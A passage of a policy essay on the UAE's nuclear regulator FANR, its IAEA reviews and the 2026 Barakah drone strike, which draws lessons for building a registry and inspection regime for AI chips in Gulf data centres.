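| Operational safety of the plant | After 2015 | Five years later |

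The operational safety review examined Nawah's plant, so it says little about FANR. The others covered at least some of FANR's work.

When the IAEA returned, it generally found progress. World Nuclear News' *UAE enhances nuclear emergency preparedness* reports that the UAE had closed most of the 2015 recommendations on emergency plans. In 2022 seven reviewers found significant improvements in protecting workers from radiation, according to Gulf Today's *IAEA experts conclude UAE made significant improvements towards occupational radiation protection* (2022). The IRRS team had suggested both reviews in 2011. It wanted the review of worker protection within two years, but the UAE took four to invite it.

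The government also set up an International Advisory Board in 2010 under Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who headed the IAEA from 1981 to 1997. The board reviewed the whole nuclear programme and published reports on it. It could advise ENEC and FANR but not give them orders.

### How much an invited review is worth

All the IAEA missions came at the UAE's invitation, and a government can choose when, or whether, to invite reviewers. The Convention on Nuclear Safety is stricter, since its members must submit regular national reports for other members to review. The UAE has submitted reports too, most recently what Gulf News' *UAE showcases nuclear safety progress at international review meeting* calls its Tenth National Report. But each country writes its own report, and the other members question it at a meeting without inspecting the plant.

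The missions also rely heavily on information from the host country. The IAEA reported that before the 2018 review of national preparations, the UAE wrote a self-evaluation on all 19 subjects and supplied the supporting documents. A team that spends a week or two in the country can check some of this, but it will probably miss a problem that nobody mentions or documents. The IAEA's *Mission Report on the Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR)* (2018) includes a disclaimer that its findings do not endorse or certify a country's nuclear infrastructure. Reviewers cannot order FANR to do anything, and they may soften their criticism because they come from regulators that receive similar visits.

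Still, the UAE has changed a good deal in response to the reviews. It kept inviting the IAEA after hearing the same complaint about waste a second time, which suggests it wanted more than praise. Publishing the reports also makes suggestions somewhat harder to ignore, because anyone can read the 2011 report and ask what happened to a particular one. FANR told the IAEA that it would publish the 2015 report too.

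The missions are therefore good evidence about FANR's organisation and willingness to take advice, but weaker evidence about how it would behave in an emergency, because Barakah had not had one before 2026.

### The drone strike of 17 May 2026

On Sunday 17 May 2026, three drones entered the UAE from the direction of its western border. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026), the defence ministry said the UAE had intercepted two. The third hit an electrical generator outside the Barakah plant's inner perimeter and started a fire. The National's *Nuclear watchdog praises UAE response to drone strike on Barakah plant* (2026) reports that this drone came from Iraq. Nobody was hurt, and radiation levels stayed normal.

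Unit 3 lost its external power supply. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, later said the Emirati authorities had reacted very quickly by shutting down a reactor, according to Arab News' *IAEA says it is offering technical support to UAE after attack* (2026).

When a reactor shuts down, the chain reaction stops, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and giving off heat. This heat is about 6 percent of the reactor's full heat output at first and about half a percent a day later. A Barakah reactor makes roughly 4,000 megawatts of heat, so half a percent is 20 megawatts, enough to boil away some 30 tonnes of water an hour. The pumps that carry this heat away need electricity, and the loss of electricity destroyed the reactors at Fukushima.

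Emergency diesel generators powered unit 3 at Barakah for about a day. The UAE told the IAEA on Monday that it had reconnected the unit to outside power, according to UN Geneva's *UN underscores protection of nuclear sites following drone strike on Emirati plant* (2026).

After Fukushima, ENEC proposed storing enough generator fuel for 24 hours instead of 8. If the plant was built that way, the larger store helped in May 2026, because the plant didn't have to rely on a fuel delivery during an attack that might not have been over. The roads were open, so lorries could probably have brought more fuel if needed.

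The thicker walls that FANR required against aircraft protect each reactor and the buildings next to it. The drone hit equipment outside those walls and cut one reactor off from its normal power supply. An accident would still have required the diesel generators to fail, and then the batteries and other backups. But an attacker who understood this could aim at the generators, and a second strike might have come before engineers repaired the damage from the first.

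The UN Security Council held an emergency session on the attack. Grossi warned the council that a direct hit could have the "most serious" consequences, according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi warns at Security Council against attacks on nuclear plants*. He visited Barakah in early June and offered the UAE technical support. The Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026) describes wider worries about nuclear sites in regional wars.

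Zawya reported that FANR's board, summarising Grossi's views, then said he had praised a "transparent, effective and coordinated response". On 18 June Al Kaabi, FANR's new director general, met the teams that had handled the incident and commended them, WAM reported. This was a month after the event and before any outside review, which is early for a regulator to praise the plant it oversees. Al Kaabi's praise would be more convincing alongside a published investigation of what the operator did in the first hours.

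### The October mission

The UAE government asked the IAEA to examine the response, and a team of six did so from 12 to 20 October. They visited the damaged area and the emergency centres, and met senior staff from the plant and FANR.

The IAEA said that the UAE had quickly restored outside power and that FANR had overseen the event effectively. It also praised changes since the strike, including better safety procedures and staff training. Karine Herviou, the agency's head of nuclear safety and security, credited the competence of FANR, the plant's staff and the grid's field operators. She told the state news agency that the operator had managed the incident and FANR had monitored it, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA commends UAE’s emergency response to May 17 Barakah nuclear plant incident* (2026). This is the right division of work, because a regulator that runs the plant in an emergency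 can no longer judge how well the operator is doing.

The team recommended that the UAE strengthen its emergency arrangements, make critical infrastructure more reliable and resilient, and improve coordination so that safety and security measures work together. World Nuclear News reports these recommendations only in general terms, which are too vague for an outsider to check later whether the UAE followed them.

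UAE bodies emphasised the strengths of the country's response. Al Kaabi said the country had a "robust and comprehensive" emergency system and had responded swiftly and effectively. Gulf News' *IAEA commends UAE emergency response at Barakah plant* (2026) opens with the experts' praise and reports their recommendations later. It also lists the UAE's adoption of the "Seven Indispensable Pillars" as a good practice. The IAEA drew up these principles for nuclear plants in wartime, and one of them is a secure supply of power from the grid, which unit 3 lost.

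The recommendation on coordination resembles one from 2011, when the IRRS team told the government to clarify as soon as possible who did what among the emergency organisations. The UAE hosted an international exercise with 75 countries in 2021, and FANR took part in 15 drills in 2025. But a drone attack involves bodies that an ordinary reactor accident might not. FANR can require Nawah to protect its generators or build a spare connection to the grid, but shooting down drones is the job of the armed forces, which FANR does not regulate.

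### The November review of learning from experience

Three weeks later the UAE announced the result of another IAEA mission, a Peer Review of Operational Safety Performance Experience (PROSPER), which examined how FANR learns from the operation of Barakah. The public account comes from WAM (2026), so it gives the UAE's version of the reviewers' conclusions.

They looked at how FANR collects lessons from the plant and uses them in inspections, safety assessments and decisions. According to WAM, they found that FANR had an established programme with clearly defined responsibilities and built its lessons into how it manages its work. This is progress since 2011, when the IRRS team recommended that FANR develop an internal procedure for passing on lessons.

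WAM also named three areas for improvement:

- the qualifications that FANR requires of its staff
- how it assesses human and organisational factors
- its systems for finding and analysing relevant experience

Human and organisational factors are the reasons people make mistakes. If an inspector finds a valve closed that should be open, he can record the error and have Nawah open it. But the cause may be a confusing label, a hurried shift change or a manager who dislikes hearing about delays, and unless someone fixes that, similar mistakes will follow. Inspectors trained as engineers are often better at spotting such errors than at working out why they happened.

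This was also the hardest subject at Barakah before the plant started operating, when unit 1 was delayed partly over the readiness of Nawah's new and mixed teams. The strike made it more urgent, because operators had to manage a fire, a power failure and the threat of further attacks at the same time.

The third area will probably matter more as FANR employs fewer foreigners who have worked at other reactors. FANR will need a system for alerting inspectors to problems at plants of similar design in other countries.

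## What the nuclear path suggests for overseeing AI chips in the Gulf

Abu Dhabi is also building one of the largest AI sites outside the United States, and it needs US permission to buy the best chips for it. The UAE appears to have no counterpart to FANR for these chips. US officials set the conditions of sale, and the companies that hold the chips do most of the daily checking. Whether the UAE could build such a regulator depends partly on whether the factors that helped FANR also exist for AI compute (the specialised chips and the data centres that hold them).

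### The campus and the approved chips

In May 2025 the UAE and US presidents attended the launch of a data centre in Abu Dhabi that will use 1 gigawatt of power, the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The full campus would need nearly as much power as Barakah's four reactors produce. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building the first phase, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

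The partners planned to switch on the first 200 megawatts in 2026. In late October it was unclear how far they had got, and everything beyond the first gigawatt was still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, as Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* notes. A chip regulator would therefore have to inspect a company at least as well connected as ENEC.

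In November 2025 the United States let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. It has also separately licensed Microsoft to ship the equivalent of 60,400 older A100 chips to the UAE, Middle East Eye reported.

A US rule of July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), went further for the UAE. It allows UAE government agencies, eight American companies with their subsidiaries, and G42 and its affiliate Core42 to receive advanced chips without a licence. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the rule does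 not define "become U.S. companies".

Saudi Arabia has no such standing approval. Washington can revoke its licence for a particular product or user, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). Qatar became a buyer in November 2026, when the United States approved 300,000 chips, up to 200,000 of them for data centres that American companies own. The United States had approved far fewer chips for Qatar's neighbours a year earlier, according to Wilkins's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined*.

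### Who checks the chips now

Three UAE bodies control trade in sensitive goods. FANR handles nuclear items, the Ministry of Defence handles military ones, and the Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation handles the rest, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *United Arab Emirates Country Commercial Guide*. AI chips would fall to the Executive Office. Permit applicants must name the recipient, describe the product and state its purpose, according to Morgan Lewis' *Overview of the UAE's Export Control Regime* (2020).

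The office can learn from such a permit which company a shipment of servers was meant for, but not whether the servers are still there a year later. It may also miss some shipments, because the UAE's control list follows lists that groups of countries have agreed on, while the United States wrote many of its AI chip controls alone. The Commerce Department's guide mentions no UAE body that counts chips after installation.

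American officials can check them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of commercial technology, has an export control officer in Dubai. BIS officials carry out end-use checks, in which they visit a foreign buyer before or after a shipment to see whether it is what it claims to be and uses the goods as promised. They can do this even when the goods needed no licence, so the July rule did not end these checks. But the officer's work covers far more than AI chips, and the guide gives no number of visits to data centres.

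That leaves the companies to do the checking. G42 has announced plans to verify the location and physical control of its American chips and to give a continuous view of their authorised use. The chips would run inside what G42 calls a Regulated Technology Environment, developed under the guidance of both governments, with screened staff, restricted access and constant logging. G42 also plans to track the use of its chips cryptographically. This system is more ambitious than a yearly count, but G42 would be checking itself.

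In Saudi Arabia, the best-documented case is a supercomputer at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST). Its American licence led to a system of user screening and outside oversight, described in Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026). Alvarez & Marsal, an American consulting firm, discloses that it is the security consultant at KAUST approved by the US Commerce Department, and that it helped build G42's environment "while at another professional services firm". Its praise for both therefore calls for some caution. *Verifying the Stack* describes G42's assurance framework as though it were already working, but G42's own announcement mostly describes what the company intends to do.

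It is less clear how Humain's chips will be checked. The Commerce Department made its approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said BIS would monitor compliance. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM it was unclear whether Humain had an arrangement like the UAE's, which includes a resident American officer.

Critics in Washington doubt that all this is enough. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, accepted that the UAE had been a good partner over Iran but said this did not show it could keep a data centre secure, according to The Jerusalem Post. US officials faced roughly the same lack of evidence when they assessed the UAE's reactor plans in 2008.

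### Supplier leverage

Suppliers may have even more power over AI chips than they had over reactors. In 2009 the UAE could choose among sellers from several countries. In 2026 no rival's chips match Nvidia's for training AI systems, and AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals, EnterpriseAM reported. The main alternative is China's Huawei, which offers AI cloud services in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. But the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, according to Reuters.

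This power weakens once the chips arrive. Unlike a reactor, an installed chip needs no fresh fuel from abroad, only electricity, cooling and occasional repairs. The United States could still withhold the next generation of chips or cut off AI services. In June 2026 it ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models. According to Alvarez & Marsal, Anthropic could not reliably tell its customers' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone the same day. It later began to restore access for vetted users. Such an order would have little effect on a data centre full of chips that can run free, downloadable models.

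The bigger difference from 2009 is that the US then required the UAE to build a legal and regulatory system before reactor exports could begin, whereas for chips, BIS judges a company's "compliance capabilities and track record" and puts it on a list. BIS praises the UAE's trade controls in the rule, but no approval in it depends on the UAE creating an inspectorate. So the UAE gains more by helping G42 satisfy BIS than by setting up a regulator to oversee G42.

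The United States also wants to sell chips. The Commerce Department said the approvals for G42 and Humain would promote "American AI dominance", and in the same statement assigned its own bureau to monitor them. The old US Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict between promoting an industry and overseeing it. Democrats in Congress have also questioned whether an Abu Dhabi investment company's purchase of 49 percent of the Trump family's crypto business influenced chip approvals, EnterpriseAM reported. They promised to investigate if they won control, and they have since won it.

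The deadline of April 2027 gives Washington another chance to ask for more. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the approval without restructuring the companies. If she is right, a UAE register of chips, open to American checks, might be a useful thing to offer instead. (That is speculation. Neither government has linked the two.)

### An inspector with a treaty

The IAEA can send inspectors to Barakah because the UAE signed agreements that give them the right to enter. No international body has a similar right to inspect AI chips in the Gulf.

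BIS visits replace only part of this. If a company blocks a check, BIS can put it on a public list of unverified buyers or restrict its purchases, so a company that wants more chips has a strong reason to allow checks. But the inspectors work for the supplier's government and look for breaches of its rules. They have little reason to ask whether a data centre endangers a neighbouring country, or whether an approved government agency is using its chips to spy on the country's own citizens, and Iran would be unlikely to trust their findings on either question.

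The IAEA's method of matching an exporter's records with an importer's would be easier to apply to AI chips than its legal powers would. A chip registry could compare Nvidia's list of serial numbers with customs records and the data centre's inventory, and investigate when a number appeared in only two of the three. The registry would need the manufacturers' cooperation, which the US government could require as a condition of export.

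### Standards and a reference plant

FANR could take its rules largely from the IAEA and its review instructions from the US regulator. Anyone writing rules for a Gulf data centre could also borrow a good deal from existing standards. Alvarez & Marsal lists American standards for cybersecurity, managing AI risks and tracing the origin of software, all of which an inspector could apply to a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

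They cover the security of the site better than they cover the chips. The IAEA has set a significant quantity for plutonium, but no comparable body has decided how many missing chips matter, how often to count them, or how far down the chain of customers an inspector should look. The word "chip" also needs a definition, since Nvidia's Blackwell processors each join two large pieces of silicon in one package and could be counted as one chip or two.

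American rules have also been unstable. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the previous administration's worldwide rules for AI chips and promised a replacement. A draft went to the White House for review and was withdrawn in March 2026. Morgan Lewis reported that the head of BIS told Congress that July that the administration no longer planned a direct replacement. By contrast, FANR's staff knew that the IAEA standards they were copying would still exist when the reactors opened.

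The KAUST supercomputer and G42's secure environment could serve as references for overseeing chips, as a plant in South Korea did for Barakah. A new authority could ask what each does to keep out forbidden users and require the next site to match those measures or explain why it doesn't.

The comparison fails on who did the reviewing. FANR drew on another regulator's evaluation and could ask for its reasons. For KAUST, the published account comes from Alvarez & Marsal, a consultant with a stake in selling the same service. Alvarez & Marsal says both sites benefited from unusual conditions, including support from heads of state, years of design time and individually negotiated licences, and that they are "not yet a population". A regulator can learn what is possible from two examples, but little about how such systems fail.

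### Many operators on many sites

Barakah, the biggest project FANR has overseen, had one owner and one coastal site. The closest equivalent in AI would have been a 26-square-kilometre campus led by G42. But in September 2026 Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that after Iranian attacks the UAE would probably split the 5-gigawatt project into a network of data centres across the country, some of them possibly underground. G42 said work was going ahead as planned.

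Each extra site needs its own inventory, access rules and visits, and G42's sites are only some of the sites that hold controlled chips. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and five other American companies may now bring chips in without a licence. UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, may do the same. Civilian inspectors would have trouble getting into a military data centre even if the law gave them access.

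It is also hard to say who the licensee should be. At a planned Saudi site in Oxagon, on the Red Sea, DataVolt will own and operate the buildings, and is developing the campus with Humain. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that Nebius, an AI cloud provider, has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 megawatts. Nebius would then rent computing power to its own customers. If one of those customers were a banned company, DataVolt could say that it only supplied the building, and Humain could say that Nebius chose the customer.

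The Nuclear Law holds one licence holder responsible even for its contractors' work, and chip oversight could use the same rule. The licence holder should probably be whichever company controls who can log in, since that company can stop a forbidden user. The owner of the building would have a smaller duty to let inspectors in and report any hardware that leaves. Alvarez & Marsal treats the division of liability among manufacturers, operators and host governments as an open question, and under American export law several of them could be liable at once.

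### From hundreds of assemblies to hundreds of thousands of chips

Humain's latest order allows a rough estimate of how many chips a campus holds. EnterpriseAM gives it as 84 megawatts and about 27,000 chips, in two parts:

| | Power | Chips | Chips per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell B300, from late 2026 | 14 MW | About 6,000 | About 430 |
| Vera Rubin, from mid-2027 | 70 MW | About 21,000 | 300 |
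| Whole order | 84 MW | About 27,000 | About 320 |

If the Abu Dhabi campus used chips at the same rates, it would hold:

| | At 300 per megawatt | At 430 per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| First 200 MW | 60,000 | 86,000 |
| First phase, 1 GW | 300,000 | 430,000 |
| Full plan, 5 GW | 1.5 million | 2.15 million |

Barakah's four reactors hold a total of 964 fuel assemblies. At Humain's average, one gigawatt of computing would contain about 320,000 chips, more than 300 times that number. The actual numbers will depend on which chips the companies choose and how much of the power goes to cooling.

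Counting all 320,000 chips would be tedious but possible. If an inspector needed two minutes to find each chip and check its serial number, a full count would take about 10,700 hours, or a year's work for six people. A manufacturer can also sell dozens of chips in a single sealed rack, so inspectors could count racks and open only some of them.

Sampling is far cheaper. If a share *p* of the chips is missing and inspectors check *n* chosen at random from the inventory, the chance that they find at least one gap is

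1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95 percent chance of finding a gap among 320,000 chips, they would have to check this many:

| Chips missing | Chips to check | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | About 300 | 10 hours |
| 1,000 | About 960 | 32 hours |
| 100 | About 9,500 | 8 weeks |

So a small team could reliably detect the loss of a thousand chips but would struggle to detect the loss of a hundred. Whether that is good enough depends on how many missing chips matter, so the lack of an agreed significant quantity is a practical problem.

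Thieves could carry off a tray of chips far more easily than a fuel assembly, and they would find an established market. Alvarez & Marsal cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers had taken the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips to China by the end of 2025. Even the low figure is close to the number of chips in the whole first phase in Abu Dhabi, though those are GB300s, which are much more powerful than H100s.

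### When every chip is present

Inspectors can account for every chip without learning who is using them. Someone in another country can rent the chips over the internet, so an operator could pass every count while serving a customer the United States has banned. Spent fuel does not pose this problem, because nobody can extract plutonium from it remotely.

Computing time has to be measured, like the dissolved plutonium in a reprocessing plant, where small errors can conceal a large loss. A site with 320,000 chips has about 2.8 billion chip-hours available a year. If its records missed 0.1 percent of them, 2.8 million chip-hours would be unaccounted for. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it used about that many, on weaker chips, to train its V3 model, one of the best of its time.

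A gap of that size is harder to exploit than it looks from the sum. Training works best on many chips connected together, so the customer would need about 3,800 of them for a month. An honest operator would notice, but a dishonest one could book the work under another customer's name. An inspector would therefore have to check contracts and customers' identities as well as machine logs, which is closer to a bank audit than to anything FANR does at Barakah.

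This is also the kind of inspection companies dislike most. Jesse Marks, head of the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it. He was talking about governments that store their data abroad, but an AI company would have the same worry about an inspector. The regulator would need to confirm who used the chips, and for how long, without reading customers' data or copying their models.

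### Ten years or fifteen months

FANR had time, which a chip regulator would not. The gap is large even if Gulf data centres open late:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Law, September 2009 | First construction licence, July 2012 | 34 months |
| Nuclear Law, September 2009 | First operating licence, February 2020 | 10 years and 5 months |
| Launch in Abu Dhabi, May 2025 | First 200 MW, planned for 2026 | Up to 19 months |
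| Start of work at Oxagon, September 2026 | First capacity, planned for the last quarter of 2027 | 13 to 16 months |

A Gulf developer on these schedules could have finished one data centre and all or most of a second by the time FANR licensed its first reactor for construction. The developer could have built at least six, one after another, by the time FANR licensed that reactor to operate.

AI chips also change faster than a new regulator can be set up. Humain will install one Nvidia generation in late 2026 and begin on the next by the middle of 2027. Large cloud companies typically spread the cost of a server over five or six years in their accounts, which is a fair guide to how long they expect to use it. If a chip regulator followed FANR's timetable, with about ten years between the law and the first operating licence, operators would be replacing their first chips about halfway through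 and would be close to replacing them again by the end. That much preparation made sense for Barakah because a reactor there may run for 60 years.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to FANR, though. ENEC did not apply to build until fifteen months after the Nuclear Law took effect, and the review then took about eighteen months. Reviewers also had to work out how a reactor would behave in an earthquake, while a registry's first task would be to find out where the chips are. FANR could act quickly when the question was simple. It licensed the search for a site five months after the law and hired about 100 people in roughly its first fourteen months.

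A registry copying that early pace could probably have an inventory within a year. It shouldn't copy FANR's separate approvals for the site, construction and operation, since each would arrive after the builders had moved on to the next stage. It could instead let companies install chips as soon as they register them, then inspect the chips. BIS has chosen a similar approach. When a company asks to join the UAE's approved list, the US Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide.

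### What a small chip registry could copy

The following outline is an inference from FANR's history, not an official plan. The chip authority would keep a register of controlled chips in the country, check it through on-site inspections, and investigate who uses the chips. FANR's 2009 law would be a good starting point.

A chip law would need to give its regulator FANR's powers to enter sites unannounced and access suppliers' data. Like FANR's, these powers would need to cover free zones and state-owned companies, because many foreign technology companies set up in free zones and G42 belongs to the country's ruling circle. The law would also need to make companies report any chip they move, sell, scrap or lose.

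Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its UAE zones. After such an attack, someone could report chips as destroyed while sending them to another country. Inspectors would have to see the wreckage and match its serial numbers before they removed any chips from the register.

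**Foreign senior staff with national trainees.** A registry that hired as FANR did would recruit senior staff from abroad, most obviously export control officers, cloud security specialists and bank investigators who trace companies' real owners. Its Emirati trainees could become useful sooner than FANR's did, because reading an inventory is easier than checking an accident calculation. They might be harder to keep, because G42 can pay very well, so the registry and G42 would need to offer comparable terms, as FANR and ENEC did.

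A few dozen people might be enough for the first phase. Random checks of a thousand chips at each of ten sites would take one inspector about two months at the pace assumed above. Most of the staff would examine customers and computer logs. The Executive Office, which already handles permits, could house them, which would avoid the delay of setting up a new authority. FANR could share its experience in training and qualifying inspectors.

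**Contracted reviewers.** KAUST has already shown that an outside specialist can oversee a sensitive computing site. FANR's example suggests changing this arrangement so that the regulator chooses the contractors and keeps the final judgement. Even with Commerce's approval, a consultant paid by the operator has a reason to keep the operator happy. Alvarez & Marsal lists conflicts of interest, accreditation and dependence on a few large firms among the questions any wider scheme must settle.

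**Invited peer review.** A chip registry could invite American export officials and specialists from other countries that host American chips to review it, and publish their findings. The reviewers would have no equivalent of the IAEA standards to measure it against, and most would be new to the work. The reviews might be most useful for finding practical gaps, such as a warehouse missing from the register.

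### What it could not copy

Even with peer review, a UAE chip registry would need an outside inspector with its own inspection rights. FANR's accounts are credible abroad because the IAEA checks them. Without such checks, other governments would have only the UAE's own claims about a company that the president's brother controls. American checks would help persuade Washington but would do less to persuade other governments.

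A regional arrangement might fill part of the gap. Brazil and Argentina, once nuclear rivals, have run a joint agency since the early 1990s in which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear sites. Gulf states could try the same with chips. A Saudi inspector in Abu Dhabi, for example, would have less reason than an Emirati one to protect G42. Yasir Atalan of the CSIS Futures Lab, an American research group, told EnterpriseAM that Gulf states will need to treat their AI investments as a shared regional project, though he was not proposing joint inspections. Political disputes could also make cooperation difficult, as the UAE cut off relations with Qatar as recently as 2017.

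A chip registry would also have to keep more secret than FANR does. FANR publishes where its reactors are and what it licenses there. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that supposedly showed the site of Stargate UAE, and named it as a potential target. A registry that published its inventory by location would help Iran choose targets. It could instead publish national totals, the number of inspections and their findings.

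The threat of punishment would be weaker too. FANR can stop a reactor by suspending its licence, and the operator can't move the reactor. A chip authority could order a data centre to disconnect a customer or switch off machines, but customers can shift their work to another country within hours. A company that depends on American chips would be more afraid of the registry reporting it to BIS. That gives the registry influence over both foreign customers and national companies, but it also gives them a reason to lobby the government to keep the registry weak.

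### The dispute over nuclear models

The best-known proposal to copy nuclear institutions came from OpenAI. In May 2023 three of its leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the most powerful AI projects would probably need "something like an IAEA" to inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies deploy them. They thought tracking computing power and energy use would help make this feasible. Their agency would judge whether an AI system was dangerous, which a chip registry could not do, but the agency would first need to know where the chips were.

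Mauricio Baker made a narrower case in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), a study of how states have checked one another's compliance with nuclear agreements. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty could be reduced to a level that states have handled before. That preparation includes developing ways to check hardware without exposing its owner's secrets, and building an incomplete system early, with the authority and precedents to expand it quickly if governments later need more. Building early is the strongest argument for a small registry in the Gulf, since it doesn't require anyone to agree on a treaty now.

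Alvarez & Marsal borrows Ronald Reagan's phrase "trust but verify" from arms control but calls the analogy imperfect, because a treaty between two states differs from conditions on how a customer may use AI. It prefers a model from finance and insurance, in which the government sets the required results and private specialists check that companies achieve them. That would be quicker to set up than a new inspectorate, but FANR's record suggests that a regulator still needs its own experts to judge contractors' work.

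Other critics object to treating AI as something governments can contain. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against basing AI policy on non-proliferation. They think limiting who has powerful AI is hard to enforce, concentrates power, and leaves society fragile if the limits fail, so they would put the effort into defences against misuse. Nuclear controls work partly because a state needs rare material and large plants to make a bomb. But once someone has trained an AI model, anyone with a copy can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train.

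Their objection is weaker against a register of large installations, because training and serving the most advanced models still takes thousands of chips in buildings with enormous power connections, and governments can find such buildings. It is a stronger objection to any claim that a register would stop dangerous AI from spreading. Someone could copy a model onto a drive and walk out with it, and an inspector in Abu Dhabi could still confirm that day that all 60,000 chips were in their racks.

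The Trump administration objects to delay. It rejected the earlier worldwide chip rule as bureaucratic and feared that the rule would push buyers towards Chinese technology. A Gulf registry that took 34 months to give an approval would confirm that fear. One that registered chips on arrival and inspected them later would add little delay, and might make American officials more willing to approve the next shipment. But BIS would first have to trust the registry's records, and the July rule contains no procedure for using them.
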